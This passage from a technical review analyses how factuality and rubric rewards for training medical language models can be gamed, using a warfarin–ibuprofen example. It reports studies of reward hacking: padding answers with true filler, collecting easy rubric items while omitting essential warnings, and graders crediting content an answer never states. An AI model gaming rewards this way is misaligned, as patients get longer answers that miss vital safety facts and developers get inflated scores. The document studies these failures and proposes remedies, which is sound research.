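The developers call w_k a saliency weight and expect it to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal ones. But as noted earlier, filler in a short sentence of its own gets nearly the maximum weight. The model can also lower the weight of a low-confidence claim by placing it in a long sentence with several other facts. Suppose each of the four warfarin claims has a similarity of 0.95 to its own short sentence, and moving the false claim into a long sentence reduces its similarity to 0.60. The false claim's share of the weight falls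 from 25% to 0.60/3.45 = 17%, and the penalty falls with it.

Grouping claims by similarity prevents the model from padding with paraphrases, but it is risky for medical text. "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin" share nearly all their words, as do claims that give different doses of the same drug. If such a pair falls into one group and the true claim represents it, the error does not affect the score. The developers acknowledge a similar problem in their cache, which reuses verdicts for claims with similar meanings and may treat slightly different doses as equivalent. They rely on the grouping and weighting to correct this, but both also depend on similarity of meaning, so it is unclear how they would separate the two doses.

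The only published results come from the model's developer. The developer tested the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and checked the claims in the model's answers.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
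| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The share of refuted claims fell by 48% and the share of uncertain claims by 43%, while the score on the main benchmark fell by about one point. But the claim checks used a more careful version of the pipeline that supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement could be specific to how that pipeline checks claims.

These rates also count every claim equally. A refuted date raises the rate as much as a refuted drug interaction, so the results don't show whether important errors became rarer. The developers give no claim counts for the models compared, so a rise in the number of true claims could account for part of the improvement.

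A separate ablation compares three rewards, with training starting from the same intermediate checkpoint. With the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 0.08. Adding a fixed penalty on the unweighted share of false claims reduced hallucinations but severely lowered the HealthBench score. The full method cut the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the HealthBench score at about 0.665.

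The last two results don't isolate the effect of weighting claims unequally, because the full method also groups the claims and gates the penalty, and the fixed-penalty version does neither. The gate more likely explains the better HealthBench score, because it removes most of the penalty from answers that have not yet done the task well. The weights probably vary too little to have had much effect.

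The developers also probed the model's internal beliefs. After training with the factuality reward, 44.9% of its refuted claims matched those beliefs, a higher share than before. They conclude that the reward mainly stopped the model from contradicting knowledge it already had, and did not add knowledge. If so, the reward would not have helped the warfarin patient whose model has the interaction wrong.

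### Coverage of a checklist

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), from researchers at Baidu, also starts from the model's existing knowledge, and uses it to draw up a checklist of claims for each question. The base model answers the question eight times. Another model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia. The researchers keep the supported claims, then remove duplicates and claims of low importance. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to 11.

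Importance therefore enters once, as a yes-or-no decision before training begins. Every fact that survives the filter counts equally. During training, a small model marks each item on the list as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. Let C, X and M be the three counts:

recall reward = C / (C + X + M)

precision reward = C / (C + X)

If an answer covers an average list of 11 items but contradicts one of them, both rewards fall to 10/11. If it omits the item, only recall falls. In the version the researchers consider best, each of these rewards has a weight of 1/4, so the contradiction lowers the total reward by 0.045 and the omission lowers it by 0.023. This difference gives the model some reason to leave out a fact it doubts, although omissions now lower the reward too.

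The remaining weight of 1/2 goes to a truthfulness reward, which determines the reward for facts not on the list. A small model trained on the verified claims scores every claim in the answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true, and the truthfulness reward is the average score. As with precision, adding obvious filler still raises the reward whenever the answer contains a doubtful claim.

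The researchers also tested a variant that averages the scores of only the claims the checklist doesn't cover, and gives full marks if the checklist covers every claim. The table shows both versions applied to the warfarin answer, with an assumed three-item checklist (avoid the combination, paracetamol, what warfarin is) and made-up truthfulness scores of 0.2 for the false claim and 0.9 for each true one. It leaves out the smaller terms for format, length and general quality.

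| Version of the answer | All claims scored for truthfulness | Only off-list claims scored |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Dangerous claim deleted | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Dangerous claim corrected | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twelve true filler claims added | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Dangerous claim corrected, year of first sale removed | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Both versions score the corrected answer well above the padded one, while Chen and colleagues' reward scores it only slightly higher. Under the variant, the filler in this example gains nothing, and the model does best by stating only facts on the list. But neither version measures the importance of facts outside the list. Under the variant, a warning that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen would lower the reward as much as a remark about the tablet's colour, and the standard version also treats the two alike.

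A more serious problem is that a fact can get onto the list only if the base model states it in at least one of the eight answers. If the model mentions the danger of combining the two drugs 5% of the time, the chance that the list includes it is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. At 30%, the chance is 94%. The list is therefore most likely to miss the vital facts that the model usually omits or gets wrong. Without the warning, the false claim that the drugs are safe together contradicts nothing on the list, and only the truthfulness score can penalize it. The researchers accept this limit because they want the model to express what it has learned, not to learn new facts.

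Preparing the lists in advance makes the rewards faster to calculate during training. The one-time preparation took about 20 hours, after which calculating the rewards took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

The ablation for the 14-billion-parameter model shows what the list and the truthfulness reward each contribute. LongWiki and Factory, like LongFact, are sets of questions that call for long answers. GPT-4.1 determined the win rates by comparing each model's answers with the base model's.

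| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore (%) | Recall on LongWiki | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Checklist only (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 48.8 | 0.68 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Both (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 61.2 | 0.68 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | 69.6 | 0.37 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

When trained for truthfulness alone, the model became accurate but unhelpful, much as Chen and colleagues found with precision alone. The checklist corrected this, but training with only the checklist hardly improved FActScore. The win rates warrant some caution because the judge compared answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, criteria that favour detail over relevance.

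These results support rewarding coverage, but they don't show that the covered facts have to be important, because the ablation varies the weights of the three rewards and leaves the importance filter unchanged. A more informative comparison is with a simple baseline that started from the same supervised model and rewarded FActScore plus the number of claims, without a list.

| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki F1@32 | LongFact F1@64 | Factory F1@64 | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory win rate (%) |
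|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore alone | 57.6 | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.184 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9 | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 70.3 | 61.5 |
| KLCF | 55.7 | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.242 | 79.3 | 66.5 |

Rewarding more claims of any kind produced most of the gain over FActScore alone. KLCF added 9 points to one win rate and 5 to the other, and its F1 scores on LongFact and Factory were nearly the same as the baseline's. Part of the remaining difference could come from the list, and part from the truthfulness model or the other reward terms. F1@K cannot separate these effects, because any K supported claims get full recall.

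### The comparison that is missing

Neither these three papers nor the reproduction reports a run that changes only the claim weights. Baichuan-M3's ablation and KLCF's baseline come closest, but each changes several parts of the reward at once. Loye and colleagues did test a change in weights alone, but those weights were not applied to claims.

Such a run would need only a small change to an existing reward. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a developer could replace the counts S and T with sums of weights and leave everything else alone. The effect on the warfarin answers would be large. With the weights used earlier (5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.5 for each filler claim), and again assuming that the judge prefers only the corrected, unpadded answer, the scores would be:

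| Version of the answer | Equal weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve true filler claims added, error kept | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Dangerous claim corrected | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Dangerous claim corrected and filler added | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The model scores highest with equal weights if it corrects the error and pads the answer, but with importance weights if it corrects the error and adds nothing else. It is an open question whether a model would learn this difference over thousands of questions with a grader that makes mistakes.

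A fair test would train one group of models with equal weights, one with importance weights and one with shuffled weights, the control suggested earlier for stored answers. It would keep the base model, questions, claim extraction, verdicts and any gate the same across groups. Each group would need several runs, because with only one run each, a difference between groups could be due to chance.

The number of test questions also matters. Suppose the share of answers with a false or missing vital claim falls from 30% to 25%. With 500 questions per group, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, so a real improvement of this size could easily look like noise. With 1,000 per group, it is about 2 points, which would usually be enough to detect the improvement if repeated runs gave similar results.

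To compare models trained with equal weights and models trained with importance weights fairly, people, or a grader that took no part in training, would have to label the vital claims in the test answers and count errors, omissions and filler separately. Ordinary precision and F1@K would favour the equal-weight models, because those models were trained on nearly the same score. Scoring every group with the importance weights from training would favour the models trained on those weights.

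## When a model collects easy weight and misses the essential points

Training on rubrics is the closest measured case to training on weighted claims. A rubric is a weighted checklist, and many of its items are facts the answer should state. Several teams have trained models on rubrics, and some have compared changing the weights with changing how the items are combined.

A rubric's weights are set before the model answers, so the model can't raise them by splitting or framing a claim, as it can when the weights are on the answer's own claims. Claims that match no rubric item don't affect the score, whether true or false. Some items require a disclaimer, a tone or a format rather than a fact.

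Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on questions that have no single checkable answer. Each rubric item is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. An answer fails without the essential items. Important items make it clearly better, optional items are welcome extras, and pitfalls are mistakes to avoid. In their explicit aggregation, a grader decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts divided by the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score. Most later work uses the weighted sum.

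### How easy items make up for an essential one

Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question has one essential item, the warning against ibuprofen (weight 5), and one important item, naming paracetamol (weight 3). Six optional items, such as the signs of bleeding and clear headings, have weight 1 each. An answer that gives only the warning and the alternative scores 8/14 = 0.57. An answer that omits the warning but meets every other item scores 9/14 = 0.64.

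*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. Deductions for pitfalls don't prevent it. If an answer loses 4 points for recommending aspirin, it can regain them by including four optional items.

The table shows how three changes to the reward would affect the example. The gate sets the score to zero if the warning is missing. The grouped version puts the warning and the alternative in one group and the optional items in another. An answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every item in that group.

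| Answer | Weighted sum | Essential weight tripled | Gate | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and alternative only | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Alternative and all optional items, no warning | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Alternative only | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

All three changes put the first answer ahead of the second. In group-based training, however, tripling the weight helps only if at least one answer in the group gives the warning. Suppose every answer omits it. Let w be the weight of the warning, E the total weight of the other items, and e the weight that an answer collects from them. Each answer's reward is then e/(w + E). Training subtracts the group's average and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation, so the factor 1/(w + E) cancels:

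(e − average of e) / standard deviation of e

When every answer in a group misses the essential points, the weight on those points has no effect, and the model learns to meet more of the optional items. With the gate, all of these answers score zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Grouping claims still rewards the optional items but no longer rewards naming paracetamol without the warning.

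Easy items also take less effort to learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same score as a reminder to drink water, although only the decision takes much clinical reasoning. The researchers checked this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which was less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing an answer.

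Material outside the rubric can also earn reward, though in theory it should earn nothing. When the researchers added correct, relevant material that no rubric item covered, the reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine. The most likely explanation is that the grader matches items loosely, so a longer answer gives it more to match.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to separate two reasons a rubric score can rise while answers get worse. The grader may credit items that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out things that matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. One pair of runs used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models graded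 the answers for evaluation only.

To measure grader errors, the researchers looked at the items the model had earned since the previous checkpoint. With the weak grader, the share of this new weight that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: they accepted part of a multi-part item, inferred content that the answer never stated, or accepted something on the same general topic.

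A better grader did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

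Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something, whether a fact, a disclaimer or a format, had 90.2% of the weight. Items that penalise something undesirable had 8.6%, and these included every item that required the grader to check whether a statement was true. During training, the share of reward items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty items they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The physician-written rubrics of HealthBench are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on reward items and 22.5% on penalty items.

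The answers also became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Ryu and colleagues later trained the same base model on the same medical data and found that a weighted sum made answers 3.8 times as long. Answers that met more of the items on what to include tended to be longer and contain more claims, but meeting more of the items on what to avoid was not linked to either.

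The researchers caution that this analysis is correlational, so it does not establish that the lopsided weights caused the growth in length or the extra errors. They also trained each configuration only once. They suggest changing the weights of the two kinds of item as a next experiment.

### Remedies that change the weights

MetaRubric adjusts the weights during training so that they follow the model's current errors. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, sort items into four classes of severity: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication (something the answer must not recommend). Each class has a higher base weight than the one before. At the end of each training stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the model fails each group of similar items. The weight of an item in group g is

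w = base weight · exp(τ_g)

and after each stage the adjustment changes to

τ_g + η · (error rate of g − average error rate)

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the model fails a group of must-have items 60% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%. With η = 1, the group's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.2), or 22%.

Fan and Yoon limit these changes so that frequent failures on trivial items don't dominate the reward. If the base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, no weight could rise above double or fall below half its base value. That limit alone would let a should-have item doubled to 4 outweigh a must-have item halved to 2, so they add a second rule that preserves the order of the classes.

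MetaRubric as a whole raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary training with a fixed rubric. On HealthBench-Hard the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. These gains can't be attributed to the weights, because MetaRubric also rewrites vague items, trains on altered versions of each prompt, and changes how the reward combines its parts. For example, an item's credit is the lowest of three scores for whether the answer fulfils the item, contains the required content, and supports it. The method also takes more computation, since it needs the altered prompts, the extra grading pass, and a second model that answers test questions from each response.

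Fan and Yoon's experiments show why weights alone may not be enough. They took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited with an item and deleted everything that met the item, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Because such errors are so common, tripling the weight of the warfarin warning would often triple the reward for an answer that omits it.

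*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the weights by removing a random 30% or 50% of the rubric items from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three. The same shortened rubric applies to all answers in a group, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a model can't rely on a trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, if the item that rewards it is often missing.

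They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from other datasets. The table shows the stronger model's scores, and the late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Ordinary training, best checkpoint | Ordinary training, late average | 30% removed, late average | 50% removed, late average |
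|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in all but one case, and it adds almost no computation because the grader checks the full rubric in one call anyway. But in every row, the best checkpoint of ordinary training scored higher than the late average with dropout. Picking the best of many noisy checkpoints slightly inflates its score, but in science the gap is at least 9 points. A developer who can tell when to stop may therefore gain more by stopping early than by using dropout.

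The stronger model that revealed the peak costs 20 times as much per token as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They sample answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much the probability the model assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the point where their panel's scores peaked. But the gap tracks how well answers satisfy the rubric, so a developer could not use it to detect that the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

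Dropout also doesn't stop a model from making up for missing essential points with easy ones. When half the items are removed at each step, the warfarin warning doesn't count in about half of the steps, and an answer that omits it loses nothing in those steps. Averaged over many steps, each item keeps its relative weight.

If several items reward the same thing, removing items independently often leaves at least one of them in place. With three such items and a removal rate of 50%, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that removes similar items as a block, which further improved the stronger model's scores.

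### Remedies that change how items are combined

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses the gate on essential items described earlier to train a model that answers questions about images. With three sets of training data, the model averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks. A model whose reward checked only the final answer averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4.

This comparison is weak evidence about the gate's effect, because the baseline had no rubric and the new method also hides reference answers from the grader, uses fixed rules to check whatever they can check, and rescales the scores within each group. The paper reports no run without the gate. Its rubrics are also short, with about three items per question in the grader's training data, so a response has few easy items to make up for missing an essential one.

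A gate's reliability depends on its grader. The researchers wrote answers designed to win credit without stating the correct answer, and their trained grader wrongly credited items 18.0% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when a language model judged every item itself, without the fixed rules. For a question about which part of a power station makes steam, a language model gave full credit to an answer that said "main heat exchange vessel" and never "boiler".

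*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which groups the items instead. Before training, a language model sorts each question's 20 to 30 items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. It then rewrites each group as one paragraph ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The grader gives one verdict per group, and the group's weight is the sum of its items' weights.

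If the items in a group are independent, improving one of them raises the expected reward only in proportion to the chance that the answer meets all the others. Meeting one easy item therefore adds almost nothing to the reward when the model rarely meets the rest of the group. A high score on one group can still offset a low score on another, and the model still gains by adding material. ProRubric's medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 after training on the weighted sum.

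FORK, Ryu and colleagues' combination of rubric recall and precision, targets the extra text a model adds while collecting easy items, but it doesn't require the model to cover any particular item. Its main drawback is the amount of grading, because the grader must match sentences to items and check whether every sentence is true. The training grader's judgments of necessity correlated only 0.53 with those of stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

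### New weights and new combinations on the same rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the most direct test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with different rewards, three times each, and scored the answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers did not use in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or hard to find in the text.

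The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, gave formatting and duplicate items no weight, and turned items that asked for needless tests into deductions. Every item still counted separately.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items, unchanged, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
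| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The new weights made no measurable difference, but grouping the same items, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the maximum length of answers barely helped, with a score of 27.1. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, so the gain did not depend on strictness. With each of the better rewards, the grader no longer scores each item alone.

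More extreme weights might have done better. Critical items made up 13.5% of the rubrics. If all items started with equal weights, tripling the critical items' weights gave them about 38% of the positive weight, so the other items could still outweigh them. The weights would also have had no effect in groups where every answer missed the same critical item, and little useful effect where the grader credited a warning buried in a long answer.

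Another experiment shows that changing the rubric itself can improve a weighted sum. The researchers added one item, worth between a sixth and a third of the new total weight, that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, nearly as much as from grouping, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The item covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. A developer who knows what the rubric lacks could still use this approach.

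None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1, but training the model to copy good answers to similar questions, with no reward, raised it to 66.3. A language model gave both scores, and its agreement with individual physicians (0.62) is close to that of physicians with one another (0.65). The advantage of regrouping also varied by subject. In science, where items require derivations, grouping them unchanged recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups. In creative and other writing tasks, the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

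Ryu and colleagues tested the kind of reweighting that Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested, using a language model to raise the weights of all items about things to avoid. The table compares this reward with others on the medical rubrics. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, without seeing a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate, medical test set (%) | Win rate, HealthBench (%) |
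|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Heavier weights on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Two general items added (necessary, correct) | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| The same two requirements for each sentence, combined with recall | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 63.4 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

The plain weighted sum won only 3.1% of comparisons on the medical test set. The 10.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a method that adds new items during training. Putting heavier weights on things to avoid slightly raised the win rate on the medical test set but lowered it on HealthBench.

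The third and fourth rows are the most informative because both rewards require the answer to be necessary and correct. Adding these requirements as two more items in a sum hardly changed the result, because an answer could fail both and make up the loss elsewhere. When the grader applied them to each sentence and the reward combined the result with recall in a harmonic mean, the win rate on the medical test set rose from 4.3% to 44.0%. Part of that gain may come from checking each sentence, since the two rewards differ in this as well as in the formula.

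FORK's lead over the method in the fourth row is less certain. With a different prompt for the judge, FORK won 84.8% of comparisons on the medical test set and the other method won 84.6%. Ryu and colleagues left the weighted sums out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the weighted sums' very low win rates also depend on the prompt.

A third comparison supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues replaced dropout with POW3R, a reweighting method that gives more weight to the items on which a group's answers differ most. POW3R scored below ordinary training with fixed weights.
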